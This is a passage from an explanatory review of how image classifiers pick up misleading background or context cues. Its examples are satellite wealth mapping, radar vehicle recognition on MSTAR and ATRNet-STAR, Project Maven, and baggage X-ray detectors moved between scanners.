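In the first six countries, the urban model ranked places by wealth nearly as well as the wealth model did, although its training labels contained no information about wealth. The test resembles a background-only control. It shows that urban appearance alone can produce most of the wealth model's accuracy, but not that the wealth model relied on it. In India and the United States, the wealth models must have used a lot of other information.

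The results within urban and rural areas support the same explanation. The wealth models' rank correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places alone, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places alone. In every country, at least one of the urban and rural correlations was more than 0.09 below the national one.

Urban appearance is a genuine sign of wealth, which makes it different from a hospital's side marker. In all ten countries, urban places were richer on average. But urban appearance becomes misleading when the task changes from finding poor places in a whole country to finding poor neighborhoods in its cities, where nearly everything looks urban. Chest drains caused a similar problem because they were a reliable sign of a collapsed lung in past X-rays but didn't help identify one in untreated patients.

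### What this does to aid

Aiken and colleagues simulated programs that gave aid to the poorest fifth of places, as ranked by the model. National programs reached between 54% and 71% of the places that were truly in the poorest fifth. Programs limited to cities reached 46% to 65%, and programs limited to rural areas reached 38% to 73%. Aid agencies often run these narrower programs, and a model's national accuracy would lead them to expect better results than they would get.

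The national programs also divided aid between urban and rural areas differently than programs based on the surveys would have. In eight countries, the rural share was too low, by up to five percentage points. In Peru, for example, 97.4% of the poorest places were rural, compared with only 92.4% of the places the model selected. In the Philippines and the United States, the rural share was two to three points too high, and the programs missed some of the urban poor.

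Model uncertainty could explain the result in the eight countries without a misleading cue. When a model is uncertain, its predictions move toward the average, so very poor rural places look less poor than they are. Aiken and colleagues checked this by adding random noise to the survey data until its error matched that of the satellite model. Aid based on the noisy data also gave rural areas too little, and in many of these countries the shortfall was larger than with the satellite model.

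Random error cannot explain the results in the other two countries, where the noisy data shifted aid away from rural areas but the satellite model shifted it toward them. A model that treats urban appearance as wealth would make this mistake, since it would overlook poor neighborhoods in built-up areas. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times with different training places. In the United States, the more closely a model's wealth predictions followed the predictions of urban appearance, the more aid went to rural areas (correlation 0.47). The correlation was 0.19 in the Philippines and between −0.11 and 0.12 elsewhere. These results are good evidence that reliance on urban appearance misdirected simulated aid in the United States, and weaker evidence that it did so in the Philippines.

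Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. One shifts the urban and rural predictions separately so that each group's average is right. It often improved the division of aid, but in the Philippines and the United States it could make the error worse by moving still more aid to rural areas. The other sets a separate cutoff for each group, based on how many of its places are poor. In every country, this brought the division of aid close to the one based on the surveys.

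Both corrections require official labels of which places are urban. When the researchers used the satellite model's predictions of these labels instead, the corrections mostly stopped working, probably because the predicted labels added little information to the wealth predictions. Neither correction can improve the choice of places within the urban or rural group, because adding the same amount to every rural prediction, for example, leaves their order unchanged.

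The same feature can also indicate different levels of wealth in different countries. Koh and colleagues give the example of metal roofs, which distinguish richer households from poorer ones with thatched roofs in Kenya and Uganda but might indicate a poor home in another country. When they trained on the same number of images drawn from all 23 countries, the rural correlation in the test countries was 0.60 instead of 0.46. This shows that the relationship between appearance and wealth varied by country, but not which features were responsible.

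Coordinates also help on PovertyMap. A version of Crasto and Rolf's method, which uses location to rescale and shift the image features, raised worst-group correlation to 0.57, compared with 0.45 for ordinary training and 0.53 for the previous best method. Some of the gain may come from the coordinates themselves rather than from better interpretation of the images, because nearby places tend to be similarly wealthy, even across a border.

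### Measuring whether errors cluster

Continents and urban–rural labels are coarse groups, and a model could fail in one province while its continental average looked normal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEOBS*, developed a set of scores that measure whether errors cluster in space without relying on such borders. Three of the scores work as follows:

1. Mark every test image on a map as right or wrong.
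2. Draw a circle around a location and find the share of right answers inside it.
3. Divide the circle into patches, and find the share in each patch.
4. Measure how far each patch differs from the whole circle, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Average the results, giving more weight to patches with more images.
5. Repeat for many circles and combine the scores.

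The shape of the patches determines what kind of clustering the score detects. Square patches show whether errors cluster at a particular scale, rings show whether accuracy changes with distance from the center, and wedges show whether it changes with direction.

For example, a circle might contain 100 images, 60 of them classified correctly, and be divided into two patches of 50. If the model classifies 30 images correctly in each patch, the score is zero. If it classifies 45 correctly in one and 15 in the other, the divergences are 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31 and 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.19, which average 0.25. Overall accuracy is 60% in both cases.

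Wang and colleagues found no strong relationship between these scores and accuracy. They compared two foundation models for satellite imagery, SatMAE and CROMA, on a version of FMoW with images from the Sentinel satellites. After further training on the task, SatMAE reached 64.8% accuracy and CROMA 52.7%, and CROMA's score for clustering in squares was about 28 times as high as SatMAE's. On another dataset, of European land cover, CROMA was more accurate than SatMAE (97.4% against 74.3%), but its errors were again more clustered than SatMAE's. The scores can be compared only within one dataset, because they depend on the size of the circles and patches.

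Giving a classifier an image's coordinates did not by itself spread its errors more evenly. On the standard FMoW images, four ways of adding location raised accuracy from 69.8% to at most 70.7% and left the clustering scores about the same. Wang and colleagues suspect that such models can overfit to places with many training images.

A model can get a low clustering score because it is wrong nearly everywhere, which leaves little room for its accuracy to be uneven. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, classified only 5.7% of the Sentinel images correctly, yet its score was far lower than CROMA's. Wang and colleagues also left out circles in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, since these can make the calculation fail, so the score can omit an area where a model gets everything wrong. The scores can show where to look for a misleading cue but not whether there is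 one, and they are most useful alongside a plain map of accuracy.

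## Military vehicle recognition in new terrain

The best-known story about a misleading contextual cue concerns tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs held back from training but failed on a new set. In the original set, the tank photographs had all come from sunny days and the others from cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

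The tank story is probably a legend. The online essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions, which disagree about the decade, the country, whose tanks they were, and whether the sun shone on the tanks or on the empty woods. None leads back to an original report. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who published one of the earliest versions in 1992, called it a legend.

The rumor probably began with a question from the audience at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, about 50 years earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks and suggested to the speaker that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin did not say that anyone had checked. The essay connects the talk with a real Army project of the early 1960s. That project's researchers processed their aerial photographs in a way that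 removed overall brightness, so their system probably could not have made this mistake. The Army classified the project's final reports, which may have helped the rumor spread.

The essay recommends using real examples instead. Radar images of military vehicles provide one, and researchers have studied it since 2004.

### Radar images and the MSTAR benchmark

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. Combining echoes from many points along its path gives it the sharpness of a much larger antenna. It works at night and through clouds, which makes it useful to armed forces. In a SAR image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the radar beam could not reach. The ground surrounds both, and radar engineers call it clutter.

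The standard test for recognizing vehicles in such images is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which two US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. It has ten types of vehicle: two tanks, four armored personnel carriers, a rocket launcher, an air defense unit, a bulldozer and a truck. In the usual setup, a network trains on images taken with the sensor pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Many networks now score about 99%.

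All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but differences in the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the radar echo. The training and test images of a vehicle also share the same background clutter, so a network can identify the vehicle by recognizing the ground. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) credits this finding to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored highly because of the shared clutter. They warned against expecting similar results in real conditions. The benchmark remained popular. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) described it as the most cited dataset in the field and listed the background among its major flaws.

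### How much the ground contributes

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter each contributed to a network's decisions. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its players. Here the players are the three regions, and the result, v, is the network's score for the correct vehicle when some regions are visible and noise replaces the others. With c for clutter, t for the vehicle (the target) and s for shadow, the clutter's value is

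⅓[v(c) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)].

Each bracket is the increase in the score when the clutter is added to the regions already visible. The weights average these increases over every order in which the regions could appear.

For example, suppose the score is 0 with nothing visible, 3 with only the clutter, 4 with only the vehicle, and 1 with only the shadow. It is 8 with clutter and vehicle, 4 with clutter and shadow, 6 with vehicle and shadow, and 10 with all three. The clutter's value is then 1 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 1.33 = 3.5, or 35% of the total.

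Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it was larger than the vehicle's share. The network that relied most on the clutter had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%.

One cause was the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to that of the ground clutter, which differed between vehicle types in a similar way in the training and test images. Li and colleagues randomly rescaled the clutter's brightness so that this ratio fell within the same narrow range for every type. The clutter then contributed less to the networks' classifications, which confirms that they had used the ratio. Large networks still relied on the clutter, apparently because they could recognize its texture, which rescaling leaves intact.

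Another way to measure the clutter's role is to hide it from a trained network. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, blacked out each region of the MSTAR test images in turn. By Shaya's account, accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the clutter and to 27% without the vehicle. These drops probably exaggerate how much the network relied on each region, because it had never trained on images with black areas. Networks trained on the vehicle alone score about 97% to 98%.

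### Removing the vehicle

Shaya avoided that problem by training and testing each network on images masked in the same way. In a background-only control, a black square covers the vehicle, and the network must predict the label from the background. In a target-only control, everything outside the square is black. Masking is one of several ways to check for misleading cues before deployment.

Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, an image network pretrained on photographs, and averaged three training runs for each result. The study used both MSTAR and *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a newer collection intended to replace it. ATRNet-STAR covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, from cars to trucks, in five kinds of scene and from four viewing angles. The table shows accuracy on each collection's standard test.

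| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% |

For the MSTAR background-only result, the square covered the central 96 × 96 pixels of a 128 × 128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A smaller square, 64 pixels across, gave almost the same accuracy (74.9%), so the useful information was not concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network trained from scratch scored 61.8% with the 16-pixel frame and 39.9% with an 8-pixel frame, so the result does not depend on a large pretrained network.

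The network could have used the mask itself to identify the vehicle, because vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always in the center of the image and the position of the black square might differ between types. Shaya therefore trained a network on only the outline of the mask, with no radar data. It scored 5.2%, about twice chance but far below the background-only score of 63.3%. The square was also the same size for every vehicle, so its size could not distinguish a car from a bus. These checks rule out the mask as the main source of the background-only score.

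The high score on ATRNet-STAR is surprising because its creators had criticized MSTAR for using a single grass field. Varied scenes don't remove a background cue if each vehicle still appears on its own patch of ground. The standard test also splits images at random, which has the same weakness here as it did with the camera traps. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates.

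These controls measure how well the background can predict the label. A network trained on whole images might still not rely on the background, since the vehicle alone is enough for a high score. Testing the network on new terrain shows whether it relies on the background.

### Moving to new ground

ATRNet-STAR has an official test for this. Networks train on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and are tested on three cluttered ones: a factory, an urban area and woodland. Shaya repeated the controls with this split. The middle column of the table gives accuracy on held-out images from the two training scenes.

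| What the network saw | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the mask only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Seeing the background raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points on the training scenes but lowered it by 8 on the new scenes. Accuracy fell in all three new scenes, by 9 points in the factory, 8 in the urban area and 4 in the woodland. The whole-image network must have been affected by the background, because hiding it would otherwise have made little difference.

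The results suggest that the background cue became nearly useless in the new scenes, rather than reversing as Shaya describes. A reversed cue would push background-only accuracy below 2.5%, but it was 6.9%, close to the accuracy from the mask's position alone. The harm came from the network still responding to the ground after it had stopped being informative. Unfamiliar clutter may also have disrupted vehicle recognition, even where the network had learned no link between that kind of ground and a label.

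All 40 types of vehicle appeared on sandstone in the training set, so recognizing sandstone would barely have helped to tell them apart, and the kind of terrain cannot have been the main cue. The cue was probably more specific, such as the patch of ground where each vehicle stood or the conditions on the day of the flight.

Hiding the background removed only about a seventh of the loss. The whole-image network lost 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones, and the vehicle-only network lost 64. The vehicles may look different in radar images taken among buildings and trees, where walls can block the beam and echoes can bounce between surfaces. The training data were also narrow, since 29 of the 40 types appeared on only one kind of ground. Shaya did not test these explanations separately.

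The background's share may be higher than a seventh, because the vehicle-only images still contained some ground. The visible square was 80 pixels wide, while the box around a typical vehicle was 45 by 45, so about two thirds of the square lay outside the box. A tighter mask might have raised accuracy further, but it would also have cut off more of the shadow, which carries information about the vehicle's shape.

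Still, 30.8% is a good score for this test. When the collection's creators tested networks on the same kind of image, the scores ranged from 12.9% to 33.6%, so masking brought an ordinary network close to the best of them.

### A foundation model for radar

Shaya tested whether a model pretrained on radar images focuses more on vehicles than one pretrained on photographs. The radar model was SARATR-X, a foundation model trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images.

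| Test | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, whole image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| New scenes, whole image | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, vehicle only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

The two models did about equally well on whole images in the standard tests, but SARATR-X drew more information from the background. In the new scenes, hiding the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9 points, slightly more than it raised ConvNeXt's. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a model a lot about terrain texture, but did not test this.

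SARATR-X's lower accuracy in the new scenes is weaker evidence. In the official results for ATRNet-STAR, it scored 19.5% on this test and ConvNeXt scored 16.5%, so which model scores higher depends on how researchers train them. Pretraining on radar images does not solve the problem in either set of results.

The study also tested only one foundation model and one main conventional network, each with a single training method, and it used only the strength of the radar echoes, not their phase, which radar also records. To save computing time, Shaya trained on at most 800 images per type for the standard ATRNet-STAR test. ConvNeXt scored 90.8% under this cap, compared with 96.0% when the collection's creators trained it on all the training images. The cap applied equally to the masked and unmasked images, so it shouldn't affect the comparison between them much.

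### Changing the viewing angle

A vehicle can also look different in a radar image taken from a new depression angle, which is the angle of the radar beam below the horizontal. Changing this angle changes the length of the shadow and which surfaces return the strongest echoes. These changes affect the core feature itself, so a classifier could fail even if it had never used the background.

Shaya measured the effect on ATRNet-STAR's standard split, where the same scenes appear in training and testing. Shaya trained networks at some of the four available angles and tested them at the others. Every network had 230 training images of each vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles, so adding an angle did not add data. The table gives the results for networks trained at a single angle, and its last column gives accuracy on held-out images from that angle.

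| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° | Same angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% | 88.0% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% | 87.8% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% | 89.2% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – | 82.8% |

Average accuracy over all combinations of training angles was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Adding training angles helped only if one of them was closer to the test angle. A network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees scored 71.0% on images taken at 45 degrees, but replacing half of its training images with ones taken at 15 degrees lowered this to 63.9%. The result might be different with much more data at every angle.

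A 45-degree gap in viewing angle thus produced about the same accuracy as the move to new scenes. New terrain cannot explain this loss, because the scenes had not changed. But the ground also looks different from another angle, so part of the loss could come from a background cue that no longer matched. Repeating the masking controls at new angles would have shown how large that part was, but Shaya did not do this.

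The viewing angle can also become a spurious cue. Military recognition systems often compare an image with a library of known vehicles, which may lack images of some vehicles from some angles. Shaya simulated this by training networks on images from two angles and testing them on images from the second. Thirty vehicle types had training images from both angles, while the other ten had them only from the first.

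When the network was trained on images taken at 15 and 60 degrees, its accuracy on the ten missing types at 60 degrees was 9.0%. Accuracy had been 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees, so adding 60-degree images of other vehicles made the missing ones harder to recognize. The network assigned 89.5% of the missing types' images to one of the thirty types in the library, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Every 60-degree training image had shown one of those thirty, and the network seems to have learned that the angle ruled out the other ten, much as the pneumonia classifiers had used the hospital as a cue.

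An operator might not notice, because accuracy on the thirty library types was 68.6% at that angle. The effect shrank as the gap narrowed. With training angles of 30 and 45 degrees, accuracy on the missing types at 45 degrees fell only from 71.0% to 68.6%. Since a radar system's viewing angle is known, Shaya suggests that the system pass an image to a human analyst whenever the library has no view of a candidate vehicle close enough to that angle.

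### An Air Force targeting test

Public accounts of military systems give much less detail than these experiments do. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence in its answers was 90%.

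Simpson listed changes in the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles for this test. He did not mention the terrain, though people sometimes cite the test as a case of a system failing in a new setting. Shaya's results show that a large change of angle alone can reduce accuracy to a similar level, at least in radar images. Without a test that changed one condition at a time, nobody can say which of the three changes was responsible, or whether the program had relied on a misleading cue at all.

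Simpson blamed the training data and worried more about the program's confidence than its errors. Better data may be hard to get because armed forces have few pictures of an adversary's missiles, and most of those may come from one kind of sensor. Developers of driverless cars, by contrast, can photograph more pedestrians from more angles.

### Project Maven in three theaters

The most detailed account of a military system moving between theaters is about Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Much of its early training footage came from the Middle East. In an interview with The Wire China, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026, described what happened when the military used the system elsewhere.

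By her account, the algorithms had become good enough to use in desert conditions, but their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognize tanks or objects in snow, or detect when a tank had lost its turret. Detection scores in Ukraine were between 10% and 30%. They began to recover after the military collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the algorithms.

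Green or snowy backgrounds may well have contributed. But Manson says that the objects in the Philippines were also different, and the algorithms sent to Ukraine had not been adapted to tanks. Snow can also cover part of a vehicle or change its outline, making it harder to recognize regardless of what the classifier learned about backgrounds. We can't identify the cause from the improvement after retraining, because the new images added both the missing vehicles and the missing terrain. To separate the effects of vehicles and terrain, the developers would have needed pictures of the same vehicles in both theaters, as in ATRNet-STAR, or a test on images with the vehicles removed.

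It is also unclear what the percentages measure. A detector that finds 30% of the tanks in an area has a different problem from one that finds nearly all of them but is wrong in 70% of its detections. Manson says the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no figures for how well people did the same task. The desert is not a clear baseline either, since more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. Outsiders can do little to check any of these figures because the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

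The accounts do show that moving to a new theater required new data and that the delay mattered. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the Army calling on Microsoft and Amazon to improve the algorithms overnight in the first days of the war. Kraus writes that by May 2022 an Army unit was frequently using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on its busiest day. The images also need labels, and the agency that oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

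The military has since tried to collect data before a conflict begins. In 2023 it started a large effort to gather images of Chinese ships, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was still below what anyone would want, despite the amount of data. One cause she gives, unrelated to misleading cues, is that a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

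## Baggage X-ray detectors moved between scanners

Airports, metro stations and post offices X-ray bags to look for weapons and other prohibited items. People still do most of the searching, and developers are training detectors to help them. A detector often has to work on a different machine from the one that made its training images, much as a chest X-ray network may move to a new hospital. One study of this move found almost no loss of accuracy, while others found very low scores.

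### How a scanner colors a bag

Most baggage scanners measure how much of an X-ray beam gets through a bag at two energies. Thick and dense objects block more of the beam at both energies, but heavier elements, such as the iron in a knife, block an especially large share at the lower energy. The two readings together therefore indicate the material. For a single object of thickness d, the share of the beam that gets through is

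I/I₀ = e^(−μd),

where μ depends on the material and the energy. Taking the logarithm gives −μd at each energy, and dividing the low-energy result by the high-energy one cancels the thickness. Suppose a bottle lets through 45% of the beam at the low energy and 55% at the high one. The ratio is ln 0.45 / ln 0.55 = 1.34. A bottle twice as thick lets through about 20% and 30%, and the ratio is still 1.34.

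As Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, the scanner then looks up a false color for each material. Organic materials usually appear orange, metals blue, and intermediate materials green. Where objects overlap, their values of μd add up, so a plastic bottle lying over a blade changes the blade's color.

Scanners differ in beam energy, viewing geometry, resolution and color tables, and their parts wear out at different rates. Checkpoints also differ in what people carry, since cabin bags hold different things from the bags and parcels at a metro station. Most differences between scanners change how the prohibited item itself looks, so they can harm even a detector that has never used a contextual cue. The bag and its other contents are context, and they could become a misleading cue if, for instance, most of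 the knives in the training images lay in the same few bags.

### Little loss between two scanners

In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues used two collections of X-ray images from different manufacturers' scanners. They trained three kinds of detector on each collection and tested them on both. One collection contains Smiths Detection scans of cabin bags in which researchers had placed guns, gun parts and knives. The other contains Nuctech scans from metro security checks. The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over guns and knives, the two item types in both collections.

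| Detector | Metro images, trained on metro | Metro images, trained on airport | Airport images, trained on airport | Airport images, trained on metro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 86 | 85 | 88 | 91 |
| Mask R-CNN | 84 | 81 | 85 | 79 |
| RetinaNet | 86 | 83 | 81 | 76 |

Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them, did about as well on the other manufacturer's images as a version trained on them. On the airport images, the version trained on metro images scored 3 points higher than the one trained on airport images. The other two detectors lost 3 points on the metro images and about 5 on the airport images. Most of the airport loss was on knives, where their scores fell by 7 or 8 points, compared with 2 or 3 for guns.

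The same study reports a less encouraging result from a third manufacturer's scanner, which Gaus and colleagues used to make 200 images of bags with real guns or knives and 200 of bags with L-shaped pieces of metal that resembled guns. Faster R-CNN recognized 81% of the real threats after training on the airport images and 63.5% after training on the metro images, compared with nearly 100% on the scanner it was trained on. It raised false alarms on 10% to 12% of the imitations. The researchers meant to test whether detectors could tell real guns from lookalikes, and they trained no detector on the third scanner, so the missed threats could be due to the new scanner or to bags whose threats were harder to detect.

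### Low scores across three machines

In *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2022) built the EDS (Endogenous Domain Shift) benchmark for this problem. It has 14,219 images from three X-ray machines, showing 31,654 everyday objects of ten kinds, including laptops, umbrellas, bottles, lighters, scissors and knives. Researchers packed the bags. The machines differed in hardware and wear, but the differences between their images are usually hard to see. Each detector is trained on images from one machine and tested on images from another, which gives six combinations.

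In *ALDI-RAY*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) report scores for an ordinary Faster R-CNN on all six, before and after adapting it to the new machine with a method called ALDI++. They also adapted a detector built on a transformer, a newer type of network. Cani and colleagues tested ten more recent detectors without adaptation, and the last column shows the best of them, Co-DETR.

| Training → test machine | Faster R-CNN, unadapted | Same network, ALDI++ | Transformer, ALDI++ | Co-DETR, unadapted |
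|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 30.9 | 47.7 | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| 1 → 3 | 42.0 | 59.7 | 76.1 | 68.0 |
| 2 → 1 | 35.2 | 52.7 | 68.9 | 57.2 |
| 2 → 3 | 45.8 | 61.1 | 79.4 | 70.2 |
| 3 → 1 | 46.1 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 69.2 |
| 3 → 2 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 71.9 | 70.1 |
| Average | 40.2 | 56.4 | 72.5 | 65.3 |

Neither Heidari and colleagues nor Cani and colleagues report these detectors' scores on the scanner used for training, so a score of 40 on a new scanner could reflect a large drop or just a hard set of images.

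A partial substitute is to keep the test machine the same and change the training machine. On machine 1, the unadapted Faster R-CNN scored 46.1 after training on machine 3 and 35.2 after training on machine 2. The equivalent gap was 10 points when testing on machine 2 and 4 points when testing on machine 3. The source of the training images matters, although each machine's images may also show different bags and items.

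Object size may explain some of this. Cani and colleagues found that the share of objects covering more than 96 × 96 pixels was 73% on machine 1, 54% on machine 3 and 29% on machine 2. Moves between machines 1 and 2, which differed most, also produced the two lowest scores in either direction for Faster R-CNN and for each of the ten detectors they tested. With only three machines, this could be a coincidence. If size is responsible, the problem is a change in the appearance of the item itself, like a new viewing angle in a radar image.

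### Why the studies disagree

Gaus and colleagues tested guns and knives, while most of the EDS objects are harmless household items, some of them hard to see in an X-ray. The unadapted detector's scores on EDS ranged from 87 for laptops to 17 for knives. In the 2019 study, Faster R-CNN scored 80 and 88 for knives on the other scanner, so the choice of items can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results.

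Guns are not always easy to detect either. In *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues trained six detectors on PIDray, a collection of X-ray images from airports, subways and railway stations. For guns, the detectors scored between 9 and 51 on the supposedly easier test, whose images contain a single prohibited item, and between 55 and 76 on images where someone had deliberately hidden the item. The typical gun in the training images was less than half the size of those in the easier test, but nearly the same size as the hidden ones. Size may therefore have mattered more than concealment, but it cannot explain everything, because several detectors also did badly on knives in the easier test, where the knives were closer in size to those in the training images.

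Both studies trained detectors on images with a box drawn around each object, so the boxes don't explain their disagreement. Boxes may still make baggage detectors less dependent on context than the chest X-ray networks, which had only one set of labels for each whole image. The boxes mark which part of the image is the item, though the detector can still use whatever surrounds it.

Differences between the detectors explain part of the gap. The Faster R-CNN in the EDS test used an older and weaker image network than the one in the 2019 study. Newer detectors did better without any adaptation. YOLOv8, a fast general-purpose model, averaged 55, and Co-DETR averaged 65. Cani and colleagues credit Co-DETR's transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another. But another detector with the same transformer averaged only 56, so the rest of the design must matter too. Three modules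 made for baggage X-rays lowered YOLOv8's average to between 42 and 45.

The amount of training data also differed. EDS has roughly 1,000 objects of each kind per machine, while Gaus and colleagues had about 2,000 to 3,200 images each of guns and knives.

Finally, mAP depends on how precisely a detector must place its boxes. Researchers usually measure overlap by dividing the area the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels are offset sideways by 25 pixels, their overlap is 7,500/12,500 = 0.6. The detection counts if the required overlap is 0.5 but fails if it is 0.75. Co-DETR's average on EDS was 65.3 with a required overlap of 0.5, but 45.0 when Cani and colleagues averaged over stricter requirements up to 0.95. Scoring rules can therefore account for a large difference between studies. Even so, the more lenient score is about 20 points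 below Faster R-CNN's lowest cross-scanner score in the 2019 study.

A more recent test suggests that the 2019 result is unusual. In *STING-BEE*, Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on 30,044 images from an airport security scanner and tested them on two other collections, using only the item types they had in common. Faster R-CNN correctly located and named 1.5% of the items at an overlap of 0.5. A detector that Tao and colleagues designed for moves between scanners reached 3.2%, and the researchers' own vision-language model reached 8.7%. The change of scanner alone can't explain scores this low. The training images also showed items deliberately concealed to increasing degrees, and the items varied in shape and material. Because all of these changed at once, the test shows how poorly detectors can perform in a new setting but can't identify the cause.

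### Adapting with unlabeled images

A checkpoint produces thousands of images from its own scanner, but labeling them is expensive. ALDI++ uses them without labels:

1. Train a detector on labeled images from the old machine, altering the images heavily so that it learns to cope with variation. Keep a second copy, the teacher, whose internal numbers are a running average of the detector's.
2. Take an unlabeled image from the new machine. Give the teacher a lightly altered version and the detector, now the student, a heavily altered one.
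3. Train the student to match the teacher's boxes and probabilities. It learns from the full probabilities, including uncertain ones, so there is no need to choose a cutoff for which guesses to trust.
4. Keep training the student on labeled images from the old machine as well, in equal numbers, so that it does not drift away from the correct labels.

The teacher's predictions are imperfect, so the method depends on the first step producing a detector that already works reasonably well on the new machine. The wider framework can also train the network to produce similar features for images from the two machines. ALDI++ leaves this out because it made training less stable and had little effect on accuracy.

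With the same image network, ALDI++ raised the average on EDS from 40.2 to 56.4. The true gain may be smaller. Heidari and colleagues also list scores by type of item, which average 49.6 for the unadapted detector and 62.0 for the adapted one, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. The two sets of averages agree closely for the five earlier adaptation methods in the comparison, so the averaging method probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch. If 49.6 is the right starting point and 56.4 the right result, the gain is only 7 points.

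The gains were largest for items that the unadapted detector often missed. Scores rose from 17 to 41 for knives and from 27 to 57 for scissors, while the score for umbrellas fell from 85 to 77. The transformer version averaged 72.5, but Heidari and colleagues did not test it without adaptation, so some of its advantage over the older network must come from the transformer. Co-DETR had reached 65.3 without any images from the new machine.

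Unlabeled images could help a detector adapt to new colors and sizes, or stop it from relying on the contents of the bags in its original training images, so successful adaptation doesn't show what had gone wrong.

### Threats added by software

Real bags containing weapons are rare, so developers sometimes paste an X-ray of a weapon into an image of a harmless bag. To make the composite realistic, they multiply the two images. If the bag lets through half of the beam at some point and the gun lets through a tenth, the combined image should show a twentieth. Multiplying the false-color images is only an approximation, because the color table has already transformed the measurements.

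Pasting threats into bag images can leave traces, such as a sharp edge or noise that doesn't match the rest of the bag. If every threat in the training data is pasted in and every harmless bag is untouched, those traces predict the label perfectly. They would be useless at a checkpoint because scans of real weapons don't contain them. Such a dataset would have the same flaw as those used to train the early COVID-19 detectors, whose positive and negative images came from separate collections.

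A detector could use the traces to place its bounding box even when every image contains a threat. OPIXray, a widely used benchmark of knives and scissors, may have this weakness. Velayudhan and colleagues describe its 8,885 scans as synthetically generated, and each one contains at least one prohibited item.

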